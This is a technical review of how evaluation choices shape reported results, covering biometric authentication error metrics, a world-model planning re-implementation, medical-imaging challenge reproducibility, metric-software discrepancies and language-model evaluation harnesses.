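Researchers can avoid choosing between the mean and the median by showing all the values. With ten users, a paper can list them. With hundreds, it can plot them or give *quantiles*, the values below which a given share of users fall. The median is the 50% quantile. The 90% quantile shows how bad the system is for the worst tenth of users, which is closer to what a security team wants to know.

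Quantiles near the end of a short list are imprecise, and software packages calculate them differently. For the ten users, one common rule gives 18% as the 90% quantile, and another gives 20.2%.

It is simpler to report the share of users in each of several EER ranges. Ineza and colleagues use four. In those ranges, six of the ten invented users would fall below 5%, two between 5% and 10%, one between 10% and 30%, and one above 30%. This makes it easy to see that the system works for most people and fails badly for one.

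Even a complete list of per-user EERs hides differences between impostors, because each value averages over all the impostors who attacked that user. Eberz explains why this matters for a system that keeps checking who is using it. A false accept rate of 10% could mean that the system accepts every impostor's samples 10% of the time. Most intruders would then fail the first check, and if the checks were independent, only one in a thousand would pass the first three. The same rate could also mean that the system always accepts one impostor in ten, who could use the device indefinitely, and never accepts the other nine.

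To distinguish these cases, a reader needs the false accept rate for each pair of user and impostor. A table of all the pairs, which Eberz calls a *confusion matrix*, also shows how often the system accepts each user's own samples. The table has 100 cells for ten users and 220,900 for 470. Only two of the 25 systems in Eberz's review came with a confusion matrix, although a research team could easily publish one as a data file.

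Uneven errors are not always bad. Eberz argues that false accepts are least harmful when spread thinly over all pairs, but that it may be better for false rejects to fall on a few people. Those people can log in another way, whereas a small false reject rate for everybody would interrupt the whole office several times a day. This works only if somebody identifies them and offers them an alternative.

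### The Gini coefficient

*Evaluating Behavioral Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, the 2017 paper that became part of Eberz's thesis, proposed reporting the *Gini coefficient* alongside the mean error rate to show how unevenly errors are spread across users. Economists use the coefficient to measure income inequality. Here, it is 0 if every user has the same error rate and approaches 1 if one user in a large group has all the errors.

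To calculate it, sort the n users from the lowest error rate to the highest and call the rates x₁ to xₙ. Then

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)) − (n + 1)/n

For the ten users, the sum in the first bracket is 4 + 10 + 24 + 42 + 72 + 162 + 400 = 714, leaving out the three zeros. The EERs add up to 80. So

G = 2 × 714 / (10 × 80) − 11/10 = 0.685

If the users are sorted from lowest to highest error and their cumulative share of the total error is plotted, equal error rates give a straight diagonal line. For the ten users, the curve lies far below the diagonal because the best five contribute less than 4% of the error and the worst two contribute 72.5%. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

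Eberz considered several other measures. The highest false accept rate was 100% in most of the datasets, so it couldn't distinguish between them. The standard deviation doesn't show whether the variation comes from a few extreme users or many moderate ones. *Kurtosis*, a measure of how extreme the outliers are, can help tell these cases apart, but there is no obvious way to rank systems by two measures at once. The Gini coefficient gives a single ranking, and it doesn't change if all the error rates double.

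That last property also makes it easy to misread, as a few changes to the ten users show:

| EERs of the ten users | Mean | Median | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 8.0% | 3.0% | 0.685 |
| 8% for everyone | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0 |
| As before, but the user at 9% improves to 0% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 0.745 |
| As before, but everyone gets 10 points worse | 18.0% | 13.0% | 0.304 |

The coefficient measures how evenly errors are spread across users, not how many errors there are or how much harm they do. It can therefore rise when one user improves and nobody gets worse, and fall by more than half when everyone gets worse.

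Two of Eberz's eye-movement datasets have nearly the same coefficient for false rejects, but the system rejected the affected users at very different rates. In the single-session data, the coefficient was 0.93, and the system rejected a few people almost every time. In a test with ten people browsing the web, it was 0.90, the highest value possible with ten people, because nine had no false rejects. The EER in that test was only 0.89%, so the system rejected the tenth person roughly one time in ten.

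This weakens one of the 2017 paper's best-known conclusions, that a feature which lowers the average error can make a system less secure. The evidence comes from Eberz adding pupil width to the other eye-movement features. Each cell below gives the value without pupil width, then with it.

| Time between training and test | EER | Gini coefficient of false accepts | Pairs in which the system always accepted the impostor |
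|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 19.83%, then 6.90% | 0.77, then 0.92 | 9%, then 2% |
| Different sessions | 17.11%, then 7.99% | 0.74, then 0.90 | 3%, then 2% |
| Two weeks | 17.52%, then 8.43% | 0.74, then 0.87 | 5%, then 1% |

Eberz takes the higher coefficients as a sign of more systematic errors. The explanation given is plausible: pupil width is stable, so it separates most people well but keeps confusing people whose pupils are the same size. However, the share of impostors who always got in, the people this argument concerns, fell in all three comparisons. Eberz distrusts this count because there were few samples per pair, and one sample can turn 100% into slightly less. Even so, the count gives no evidence that adding pupil width made the system easier to break into.

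Much of the rise in the Gini coefficient follows from the lower mean. For error rates between 0 and 1, the coefficient can't exceed one minus the mean, because a mean of 20%, for example, requires at least a fifth of the pairs to have errors. In the single-session data, this limit was about 0.80 without pupil width and 0.93 with it, and the measured values were just below it in both cases.

The same limit shows that another coefficient in the thesis is wrong. The thesis gives 0.87 for false rejects in a set of walking data with an error rate of around 30%, but at that error rate the coefficient can't be much above 0.7.

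Eberz's advice to report the Gini coefficient together with the mean is sound, because a high coefficient means that the mean describes few actual users. The coefficient is a poor guide for choosing features unless the researchers also check how many impostors always get in. Readers should also check which Gini coefficient a paper uses, because in machine learning the name often refers to a measure of how well scores separate two classes. That measure is calculated from the area under the ROC curve and does not describe differences between users.

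### Looking at each user's threshold

In *SoK*, a survey of systems that recognise people from the way their bodies disturb a Wi-Fi signal, Braga, Rocha and colleagues (2025) also ask researchers to report an EER for each user and the Gini coefficient. They recommend plotting histograms of genuine and impostor scores on the same axis, so that readers can estimate both error rates at any threshold.

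Braga and colleagues tried these measures on recordings of 20 people who held a palm 5 cm above a small computer's antenna. A neural network had the lowest EER of six models, at 0.14%, and a random forest had 0.28%. They then looked at the threshold at which each user's two error rates were equal. They class the thresholds of 14 users as extreme with the neural network, compared with two with the random forest, and conclude that the random forest is the safer choice.

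If each user has a separate threshold, an extreme one such as 0.98 works as well as 0.5, provided it separates the samples in the same way. The spread of thresholds becomes a problem if the designer wants one shared threshold, as with Ana and Ben, or if users' scores drift after enrolment. In either case, a difference of 0.14 points in the average EER would be a weak reason to choose the neural network. To show that the random forest is safer, Braga and colleagues would need to compare the two models' errors with a shared threshold or on recordings from a later day.

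Reporting error rates for each user is still unusual in the field. In the survey's comparison, 62.5% of the earlier Wi-Fi systems had no reported EER, false accept rate or false reject rate.

### Averages over tasks and training runs

Researchers face the same choice when they average over tasks. Eberz tested ten people's eye movements during five tasks. The EER was 0.89% for browsing, 1.17% for reading, 1.86% and 3.93% for two videos, and 4.80% for writing. The mean is 2.5% and the median is 1.9%. All five results come from training and testing on the same task, so no average of them shows how the system performs when the tasks differ. When Eberz trained on the first video and tested on reading, the EER was close to 50%, or 18.7% after correcting for screen brightness.

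Tasks cause more trouble in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers often test these programs on dozens of video games and express each score relative to a human player's. If a program scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 20 times the human score on five games, its mean is 4.3 and its median is 0.5. Judged by its mean, the program plays far better than the human, but it beats the human at only one game.

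*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) criticises both the mean and the median. A few games with huge scores can dominate the mean, and a program could score zero on almost half of the games without changing the median. The paper recommends the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results from all games and runs and averages the rest. It also recommends confidence intervals, because researchers often train each program only a few times per game. Finally, it recommends plots that show what share of runs reached each score.

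The interquartile mean uses more of the data than the median does, and one extreme game score can't distort it, but it is less suitable for security. For the ten invented users, it is 3.5%, because it leaves out the people at 18% and 40% along with those at 0%. An extreme score in one game may have little to do with the program's general ability, but a buyer needs to know about a person the phone can't recognise.

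A neural network's result varies with its random starting point, so researchers also have to summarise repeated training runs. Some report the mean over several runs, and others report the best one. If the EERs of repeated runs follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs will on average be 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the best of ten will be 1.54 below. For a method with a mean EER of 8% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a team that publishes the best of ten runs will typically report about 6.5%, while someone who re-implements the method perfectly and trains it once should expect 8%.

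The gap can be much larger for an unstable method such as STAR, the re-implemented eye-movement method. The EERs of its four versions had a standard deviation of 6.2 points at one year. Under the same assumption, the best of four such versions would on average have an EER about 6 points below the mean.

Researchers can legitimately choose the best run if they choose it on separate validation data and then test only that model. The test result is a fair estimate of that trained model's performance, and rerunning the saved model should reproduce it. Someone who trains the method again gets a new run from the full distribution, so a paper meant to help others re-implement its method also needs to report the mean and spread of results across runs.

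## Protocol choices that papers leave out or contradict

Many swipe researchers did not write down how they split their data, so a second team cannot copy that part of the protocol. Other researchers describe one setting but use another in the code they release. In both cases, anyone who rebuilds the method has to guess, and a reasonable guess can change the result far more than any of the choices measured on swipes.

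### A planning model with two sets of instructions

A *world model* is a program that predicts how a scene will change after an action. A planner can use it to test actions before carrying any of them out. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a small world model that turns each image into 192 numbers and predicts the next image's numbers from the current ones and the action. Its planner generates 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are nearest the goal, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats.

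The simplest of the four tasks in the LeWorldModel paper is TwoRoom, in which a dot moves around two rooms joined by a door. LeWorldModel reached about 87% of its goals there, while comparable methods reached 97% to 100%.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, re-implemented the method for TwoRoom. Each test starts the dot at a point in a recorded journey and normally uses a later frame of the same journey as the goal. The tester must choose how many frames ahead the goal is and how many steps the dot may take (the step budget). Singh found that the method's original paper and the configuration (the file of settings released with the code) differ on both choices and on several other settings.

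| Setting | Paper, as Singh quotes it | Released configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 100 frames | 25 frames |
| Step budget | 150 | 50 |
| Rounds of search per plan | 10 | 30 |
| Images the model sees before predicting | 1 | 3 |
| Passes through the training data | 10 | 100 |

The first two contradictions may appear only in some versions of the paper, since at least one version gives 25 frames and 50 steps, as the configuration does.

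To find out which settings lead to the published 87%, Singh tested the trained model that Maes and colleagues had released.

| Goal | Step budget | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 25 frames ahead | 50 | 42 of 50 (84.0%) |
| 100 frames ahead | 50 | 6 of 50 (12.0%) |
| 100 frames ahead | 150 | 7 of 50 (14.0%) |
| The recorded journey's own target | 150 | 4 of 50 (8.0%) |

Only the configuration's settings, in the first row, give a result close to the published figure. With 50 tests, the difference between 84% and 87% could easily be due to chance. The model reached 42 goals with either 10 or 30 search rounds.

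The first and last rows use the same fifty journeys. On 39 of them, the model reached the goal only when the goal was 25 frames ahead, and on one, only when the goal was the journey's own target. In the abstract, Singh attributes the drop in success rate from 84.0% to 8.0% entirely to the choice of goal, but the step budget also rose from 50 to 150. Extra steps should help the planner, so the choice of goal is still the likely cause.

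The test was probably not meant to use a distance of exactly 100 frames. No recorded journey is longer than 101 frames, so a goal 100 frames ahead is possible only in the 6,056 journeys that ran to this limit, and only from their first frame. The paper's instruction to start from a random point would then have no effect. In 98.5% of those journeys, the program that made the recordings had run out of time before reaching its own target. Singh points out that 100 might instead be a maximum distance, but did not test this.

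Singh also blames the recordings for the low scores at 100 frames. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of Singh's own models did well on the same goals:

| Trained model | 25 frames, 50 steps | 100 frames, 50 steps | 100 frames, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Model released by Maes and colleagues | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 94% | 20% | 26% |
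| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The earlier model is the worst of the three when the goal is 25 frames away and by far the best when it is 100 frames away, so two teams that tested the models at different distances would recommend different ones. The earlier model is also the least accurate at predicting the next image, with about seven times the error of the corrected model. The other two tend to overshoot distant goals. Singh can't say whether their greater accuracy causes this, because they also take three images at a time as input, while the earlier model takes one.

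Step budgets also differ between papers about other planning models. DINO-WM, one of the methods Maes and colleagues compared with theirs, had an unlimited budget in its original tests. The benchmark published by galilai-group, which maintains a library of world models, allows it 50 steps.

### Conventions that were only in the code

Singh's first attempts to train the model failed because of four conventions that Singh eventually found in the code. For example, LeWorldModel uses every fifth frame, so the dot makes five moves between consecutive images. The original code gives the model all five moves, but Singh's first version gave it only one, so the model had to predict the next image without the other four.

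The second convention follows from the first. Each move consists of two numbers, so the part of the network that reads the moves needs ten inputs instead of two. The third and fourth conventions rescale the pixel colours and the moves. Singh reports that none of the four appears in any released configuration file, although the file that accompanies the trained model does record the ten inputs.

Without these conventions, the training error stayed at about 0.30 through ten passes over the data. With all four, it fell on every pass, and the error on held-out recordings was 0.0086 instead of 0.3064. This is the model that reached 94% of goals. Singh did not run the original training code, so the failure shows only that the configuration files are not enough to rebuild the method.

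Some of the trouble came from Singh's own measurements. The network contains *batch normalisation*, a step that rescales its internal numbers using the average and spread of the current examples in training, but stored values in testing. The stored values in Singh's models didn't match those of the current examples closely enough, and switching the corrected model to testing mode raised its error on the same data from 0.015 to 4.6. For a week Singh reported that training had failed, although the training error had been flat or falling in every run.

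Singh also tested three of the four training runs in a simplified, 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom. The copy looked right to a person, but its images were so unlike the training images that the planner did worse than random actions. In a first test of the released model, Singh supplied actions at the wrong scale and got a success rate of 46%. The program ran without an error message, and 46% is not obviously impossible.

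All these results come from one environment, and Singh trained each model with a single *seed*, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Fifty tests are also too few to show that the corrected model is better than the released one, since their scores of 94% and 84% differ by only five goals (p = 0.0625). But the released model's fall from 42 goals to 4 is far too large to be chance, so the goal settings do matter for that model. Singh asked Maes and colleagues on 31 July 2026 which settings they had used, and had received no reply when submitting the paper.

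### Seven surgical-image methods rebuilt from their descriptions

Guessing can also change which method wins a competition. Medical imaging researchers often compare methods through *challenges*, in which teams submit programs and the organisers test them all on the same images. Reinke, Grab and Maier-Hein (2023), in *Challenge Results Are Not Reproducible*, rebuilt the methods of seven teams from a 2019 challenge on finding surgical instruments in images from operations. These methods should have been easy to rebuild, because the organisers had required each team to describe its method in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

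When a paper's description was unclear, Reinke and colleagues first checked the papers it cited, then other literature, and finally copied the most popular similar program that worked reasonably well. If two readings seemed equally likely, they trained both versions and kept the one that did better on validation data.

The descriptions were weakest on how the team had chosen its final model from the versions it trained and on *data augmentation*, which means adding altered copies of the training images, such as rotated ones. Teams usually named the alterations but did not give their strength, frequency or order. Descriptions of the data split and of how the finished model processed new images also had many gaps. Nearly every team clearly described its optimiser, the standard routine that adjusts a network during training. Reinke and colleagues could not even identify the basic type of network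 that one team used.

The challenge scored each image with the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the area marked by the program (A) matches the true area (B):

Dice = 2 × (area shared by A and B) / (area of A + area of B)

The score measures overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. One of the two rankings was meant to reward robustness, so it used the 5% quantile of each method's scores.

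| Team | Original score | Original rank | Rebuilt score | Rebuilt rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.04 | 3 |
| A2 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.28 | 1 |
| A4 | 0.22 | 3 | 0.00 | 4 |
| A7 | 0.19 | 4 | 0.00 | 4 |
| A1 | 0.17 | 5 | 0.11 | 2 |
| A3 | 0.00 | 6 | 0.00 | 4 |
| A6 | 0.00 | 6 | 0.00 | 4 |

The winner changed, and teams moved by an average of 1.6 places. The paper reports an average of 1.3, apparently because its table lists team A1's rise from fifth to second as a fall of one place. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.40. The other ranking, based on how often a method was significantly better than its rivals, changed less (τ = 0.59), but its top two teams swapped places.

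The robustness scores fell so sharply partly because of how the challenge calculated them. A method that finds nothing in slightly more than 5% of the images scores 0, however well it does on the rest. A team that understood this would have chosen a final model that rarely missed an instrument, even if it raised some false alarms. Many teams described this choice only in part or not at all, so the rebuilt versions could easily miss instruments more often and score lower.

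Reinke and colleagues believe poor descriptions were the main reason for the changes. They also ranked the teams 1,000 times on random resamples of the test images, and the second ranking hardly changed, so the choice of images doesn't explain why the winner was different. Chance in training might explain it, but the study didn't measure how much the rebuilt scores would vary if the researchers retrained each method. The study also covers only one challenge.

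### One protocol and 127 students

*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026) removed most of that random variation by fixing the seed. Ding gave 127 graduate students the same protocol, and each worked independently on three of 18 datasets, such as house prices or bank customers. The protocol specified the kinds of model and their settings, a 20% test set, and the amounts of training data to try.

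The students measured how the test error fell as the number of training examples, N, grew. For each model and dataset, Ding then fitted the formula

error(N) = aN^(−b) + c

Here c is the error that would remain however much data the model had, and b determines how quickly the error above c shrinks as the data grows. If b is 0.5, four times as much data halves the error above c.

If the protocol had specified every choice, all the students working on the same model and dataset should have got the same b. They did in only 13 of the 71 combinations that at least five students had worked on. Across the 71, the standard deviation of b averaged 14.4% of its mean. In ten combinations it was 30% or more, which Ding thinks is more likely to reflect bugs than legitimate differences of interpretation.

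Ding attributes the rest of the spread to choices that the protocol left open, such as how to fill in missing values and turn categories into numbers. One student might code "single, married, divorced" as 1, 2 and 3, while another makes three yes-or-no columns. This is plausible, but Ding did not vary these steps one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

The 14.4% is also a spread in a fitted curve, not in the error rate. If b rises from 0.50 to 0.57, a change of 14%, quadrupling the data cuts the part of the error that shrinks with more data to 45% of its earlier size instead of 50%. That difference would matter for a claim that one kind of model learns faster than another, but would often be hard to notice in a single test score.

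### One metric name, several calculations

Two teams with identical predictions can report different scores if they calculate them with different software. In *Machine Learning Evaluation Metric Discrepancies across Programming Languages and Their Components*, Salmanpour, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) calculated about 60 measures with 88 packages and functions in three programming languages. Accuracy for yes-or-no predictions was the same everywhere, but many other measures differed.

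In one test, software packages calculated the precision of a model that predicted the survival of people with head and neck cancer. Most gave 0.09, two gave 0.78, and another gave both values and their average, 0.44. All were correct, but precision depends on which outcome counts as positive, and the packages had different defaults. A re-implementer who sees only a precision of 0.78 in a paper may get 0.09 from the same predictions and look for a bug in the model.

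For one set of medical images, most packages gave a Dice coefficient of 0.007 and one gave 0.99. Salmanpour and colleagues classify this as a difference in the code, but it may be another difference in defaults. The background fills most of such an image, so a package that also counts it would give a high score to a program that missed nearly all of the object. On another measure of overlap, most packages gave 0.003 and one gave 0.50. This fits the explanation, because 0.50 is about the average of 0.003 for the object and a nearly perfect score for the background.

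Another case looks more like a mistake. For one statistical test, every package gave a p-value of 0.49 except one, which gave 1.51. A p-value is a probability, so it can't be greater than 1. The two values add up to 2, as they would if the package had used the usual formula for a two-sided test without first removing the minus sign from the test statistic.

The study's explanations also need checking. On another task, some packages gave an R² (a measure of how well predictions fit) of −0.03 and others 0.02. Salmanpour and colleagues say that the second group used "adjusted" R², but adjusting R² for the number of inputs never raises it. The second group more likely squared the correlation between predictions and true values, and a square is never negative.

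### Language models and their test software

Researchers usually test a language model with a *harness*, a program that turns each test question into a prompt, sends it to the model and marks the answer. The choice of harness alone can change a score considerably. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) cite LLaMA 65B's results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, where the model scored 63.7 with one harness and 48.8 with another.

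Using the same harness doesn't guarantee the same result either. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 tests from HELM, a widely used harness whose developers publish the individual answers behind their scores. They compared their scores with the official ones question by question and found several kinds of mismatch.

In the Entity-Matching test, a model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. The official and local runs each used 1,000 examples, with the same source files, seed and numbering, but none of the examples were the same. HELM builds a table of possible pairs and draws a random sample of rows. A newer version of pandas, the library that builds the table, ordered the rows differently, so the same random numbers picked different pairs. Anyone matching the runs by example number would have compared answers to unrelated questions. Batzner and colleagues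 noticed the difference because they matched examples by their text.

In a test of reasoning, a model called Pythia had official scores of zero, and its recorded answers were empty. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a new line and the software was set to stop at the first new line, so it removed the whole answer before marking it. In a local run, the answers were not empty and some were right. The difference is probably because the official run used an outside company's service to run the model, while the local run used a different program.

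A third test, WikiFact, asks for facts and lets the model choose its words partly at random. For each of the three models, about 92% of the official and local scores agreed. Some disagreement is normal here. If a model has probability p of getting a question right on any one run, two independent runs give the same score with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

because either both are right or both are wrong. For p = 0.04, this comes to 92.3%. The individual scores can therefore disagree 8% of the time even if the model's average score stays the same. The two runs weren't quite equivalent, however, as the official records contain one answer per question and the local ones contain five.

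Pythia also gave some different answers on other tests, and Batzner and colleagues couldn't determine why. Possible causes include numerical precision and the software that ran the model.

The effect of random word choice on an overall score is often small, and it can be measured and reported. *LongR* (2026), a paper on reasoning over long texts, tests one trained model with three different seeds and reports scores of 35.79%, 36.23% and 37.77%. The average was 4.8 points above a comparison model's, so chance of this kind is unlikely to explain the improvement, but it could easily explain a gain of one point. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), the standard deviation over five runs was 2 points or less for most combinations of model, dataset and method. Neither check measures how much scores vary when the model is retrained.

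Scores can also share a name but have different units. *Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. The usual calculation is

perplexity = e^(L / n)

where L is the model's total prediction error on the text and n is the text's length. Some programs count the length in words, and others in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. For Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word from exactly the same total error. Researchers use perplexity to check how much damage they do when they compress a model to save memory. If they took the "before" figure from a paper that counted tokens and measured the "after" figure in words, a harmless compression would appear to have done serious damage.

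For AI agents, the result also depends on the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Batzner and colleagues list these scores for two models from Anthropic:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |

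The older model scores higher than the newer one with one scaffold and much lower with the other. If a paper reports a score for "Claude Opus 4.5" without naming the scaffold, that score could be either 42.2% or 77.8%.

Many published results lack the details needed to spot such differences. Batzner and colleagues collected results for 22,235 models in 31 formats. On average across formats, only 23% of records included the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and 23% included the maximum answer length. Only 27% identified the service that ran the model, the detail that would have helped explain Pythia's empty answers.

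## Comparing methods under one shared protocol

To find out which of several published methods is best, researchers can re-implement them all and test them in the same way. *Comparing Anomaly-Detection Algorithms for Keystroke Dynamics* (Killourhy and Maxion, 2009) did this for methods that analyze typing, because earlier studies had used such different conditions that nobody could compare their published error rates.

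Seven studies of people typing passwords used different evaluation conditions. They measured different timings, such as how long a person holds down each key or the time between keys. Some trained on fewer than ten repetitions of the password per user, others on hundreds. Some left out users who typed inconsistently. The studies also differed in how they set the threshold and how many attempts they allowed each user.

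The number of attempts alone can change both error rates. Suppose a system rejects 10% of genuine attempts and accepts 5% of impostor attempts. If everyone may try twice and the attempts are independent, the system locks out 1% of genuine users (0.10²) but lets in 9.75% of impostors (1 − 0.95²).

### Fourteen detectors and one password

Killourhy and Maxion had 51 people type the same password 400 times each over eight sessions. They wrote their own versions of 14 detectors, programs that learn one person's typing and score new samples by how unusual they are. They trained each detector on a person's first 200 repetitions and tested it on that person's other 200, plus five from each of the other 50 people.

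The three best detectors had mean EERs between 9.6% and 10.2%. The researchers also set each detector's threshold just strict enough to reject every impostor sample, and measured how many genuine samples it then rejected. Two of the detectors had published results for this kind of threshold.

| Detector | Published false reject rate | Rate in the common test |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.0% | 85.9% |
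| Nearest neighbour | 19.5% | 46.8% |

These figures come from the paper's tables, because its discussion misquotes them. Both detectors did far worse than published, and their order reversed.

Killourhy and Maxion didn't separate the causes of the difference. The typists and the password were new, the detectors had a different amount of training data, and the rebuilt neural network may have had less suitable settings. The measure is also unstable, because a single impostor sample sets the threshold. The published 1.0% may have been correct for the original data, but it poorly predicted how the network would compare with other detectors on new data.

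### Six ways for a phone to recognise its owner

A common test is harder to arrange when methods use different kinds of behaviour. Khan, Atwater and Hengartner (2014), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Implicit Authentication Schemes*, compared six schemes that check a phone user's identity in the background. They reused existing code for the scheme based on walking and wrote their own versions of the others.

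| Scheme | Behaviour it uses | People in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Shi-IA | Calls, texts, websites and places visited | 158 in one dataset, 42 in another |
| Gait-IA | Walking | 42 |
| Keystroke-IA | Typing | 40 |
| Touchalytics | Swipes | 61 |
| SilentSense | Touches and the phone's small movements in response | 61 |
| TIPS | Swipes, sorted by app, direction, length and curve | 61 |

Only Touchalytics, SilentSense and TIPS were tested on the same data, so comparing, say, a walking scheme with a typing scheme also means comparing two groups of people. Even these three had slightly different protocols, because Khan and colleagues followed the original papers and trained Touchalytics and SilentSense on half of each person's data, but TIPS on only 30%.

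TIPS still performed best, accepting 79% of genuine samples and only 0.43% of impostor samples. However, it needed about 51 minutes of touch data to reach 90% accuracy, while the other two needed less than eight. If the shared protocol had allowed only ten minutes of training data, TIPS would probably not have performed best.

The researchers also traced the trade-off between the two kinds of error differently for each scheme. For TIPS, they varied the score threshold, as is usual. For Touchalytics, they varied how many similar training swipes the model used, and for SilentSense, they varied two settings of its support vector machine. Each point on the Touchalytics and SilentSense curves therefore comes from a different model, and a phone would have to use just one of them.

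In their closing advice on evaluation, Khan and colleagues criticise studies in which volunteers repeat a set task in a laboratory, because real use is more varied. They collected their own swipe data from people who used a web browser, a map, a comic reader and a home-screen app as they liked for up to ten weeks. They cite a study by Feng and colleagues in which a swipe recogniser's equal error rate reached 40% on data from several apps in everyday use. They also say they found higher error rates than first reported for Gait-IA and Touchalytics, the two schemes whose original data were public, but give no figures.

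They also ask researchers to choose realistic impostors. In a survey they cite, 44% of phone users worried mainly about family and friends getting into their phones. Such people often share the owner's home and contacts, so a scheme that relies on places and phone numbers will do worse against them than against the strangers in a typical dataset.

A shared protocol should also count how often a method can't produce a decision. Gait-IA was more accurate than Keystroke-IA, but people walked enough for Gait-IA to work in only 13.1% of phone-use sessions.

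### Favourable choices combined

None of these comparisons shows how large a gap the protocol alone can produce, because the data or the code changed too. Georgiev and colleagues kept the data and code fixed and changed several evaluation choices at once.

In one set-up, the researchers made choices that lower the equal error rate (EER): they mixed iPhone models, split each owner's swipes at random between training and testing, and included impostors' swipes in the training data. In the other, they used only iPhone 7 owners, assigned whole sessions to either training or testing, and tested on impostors whose swipes the model had never seen. Both set-ups used 40 users at a time, the same features and the same support vector machine, and they repeated each one 100 times.

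The mean EER was 4.9% with the favourable choices and 13.8% with the realistic ones. Someone who rebuilt the method perfectly but made the realistic choices would therefore measure almost three times the error rate of a paper that made the favourable ones.

The gap was similar for the other kinds of model. The table compares this gap, in percentage points, with the sum of the three effects that the researchers had measured separately (phones, splitting and impostors).

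| Kind of model | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 8.90 | 8.89 |
| Random forest | 9.84 | 10.36 |
| Neural network | 7.87 | 8.99 |
| Nearest neighbour | 9.60 | 9.79 |

The almost perfect match for the support vector machine is partly luck. The separate effect of splitting is the difference between a random split and a time-order split, but the combined experiment kept whole sessions apart, which is stricter and adds about 1.5 points to the effect. With that correction, the separate effects add up to about 10.4 points, so they seem to overlap a little. They also come from groups of different sizes, and the paper gives two values for the effect of mixing phones on the iPhone 7 result, 3.1 and 4.08 points.

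The effects are roughly additive, though. A team that corrects only one of the three choices will still see more than half of the gap.

Even the 13.8% may be too low for a phone in everyday use, because the usual calculation sets the threshold from the test scores.

### What a fair comparison keeps the same

Based on their findings, Georgiev and colleagues recommend that swipe studies take training and test data from one phone model. All test swipes should be later than the training swipes, ideally from another session. The trained model should not keep learning during the test, because different updating rules make results harder to compare. Impostors should never appear in the training data. A study with many users should also report a result for 40 of them, so that readers can compare it with smaller studies.

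They also recommend publishing the data and the code. Eight of the 30 earlier studies they reviewed had shared their data, and two of those eight links no longer worked. None of the 30 had shared all of its code.

Two teams that follow all these rules can still get different results if they collect their data differently. Georgiev and colleagues compared people scrolling on their own iPhones at home with people doing nearly the same task on an Android phone in the laboratory. The mean equal error rate (EER) was 13.9% at home and 10.5% in the laboratory. They can't tell whether the place or the phone caused the difference, so they advise collecting data in conditions close to actual use.

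Their recommendations leave out other choices that affect a comparison, such as which participants to exclude, how much to tune each method, and whether to report a mean or a median. A more complete protocol comes from research on recognising emotions from brain activity. In these studies, volunteers watch film clips or music videos while electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical signals (electroencephalography, or EEG), and a model predicts which emotion they felt.

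*LibEER* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 neural-network methods on six datasets under one shared protocol. "EER" here stands for EEG-based emotion recognition, not equal error rate. The table compares its protocol with the swipe recommendations.

| Choice | Swipe recommendations | LibEER |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One phone model, and a result for 40 users | Six named datasets, with the sessions to use |
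| Preparation | No rule | Same filtering, same removal of eye movements, one-second windows |
| Split | Later swipes for testing, and no impostors in training | Usually 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with each recording kept whole |
| Tuning | No rule | Choose the final version of each network on the validation data |
| Metric | EER for single swipes, with the threshold ideally set on training data | Accuracy and F1 score |
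| Summary | No rule | Mean and standard deviation |

A neural network goes through its training data many times, and its accuracy on new data rises and falls from one pass to the next. Liu and colleagues say that many studies test the network after every pass and publish the best result, which means using the test data to choose the final model. Their protocol's tuning rule corrects this by using the validation data to choose the pass and counting only that version's test result.

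### The same networks under two protocols

Liu and colleagues first rebuilt each method and tested it under its original protocol, as closely as they could, and then tested it under the shared one. This makes it possible to tell a faulty re-implementation from the effect of the protocol. The table gives accuracy for models trained and tested on the same person. On the DEAP dataset, the task is to classify whether a person found a music video pleasant or unpleasant. On the SEED dataset, it is to classify film clips as positive, neutral or negative.

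| Method and dataset | Published | Rebuilt, original protocol | Rebuilt, shared protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDCN, DEAP | 92.2% | 92.3% | 57.7% |
| ACRNN, DEAP | 93.7% | 86.0% | 53.5% |
| TSception, DEAP | 61.6% | 61.9% | 51.5% |
| NSAL-DGAT, SEED | 96.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% |
| RGNN, SEED | 94.2% | 84.7% | 76.6% |
| DGCNN, SEED | 90.4% | 89.5% | 82.6% |

The rebuilt CDCN matched its published accuracy almost exactly, so the new code was probably faithful. Under the shared protocol, its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 57.7%, only a little better than guessing between two answers. A team that had started with the shared protocol might have spent weeks looking for a bug.

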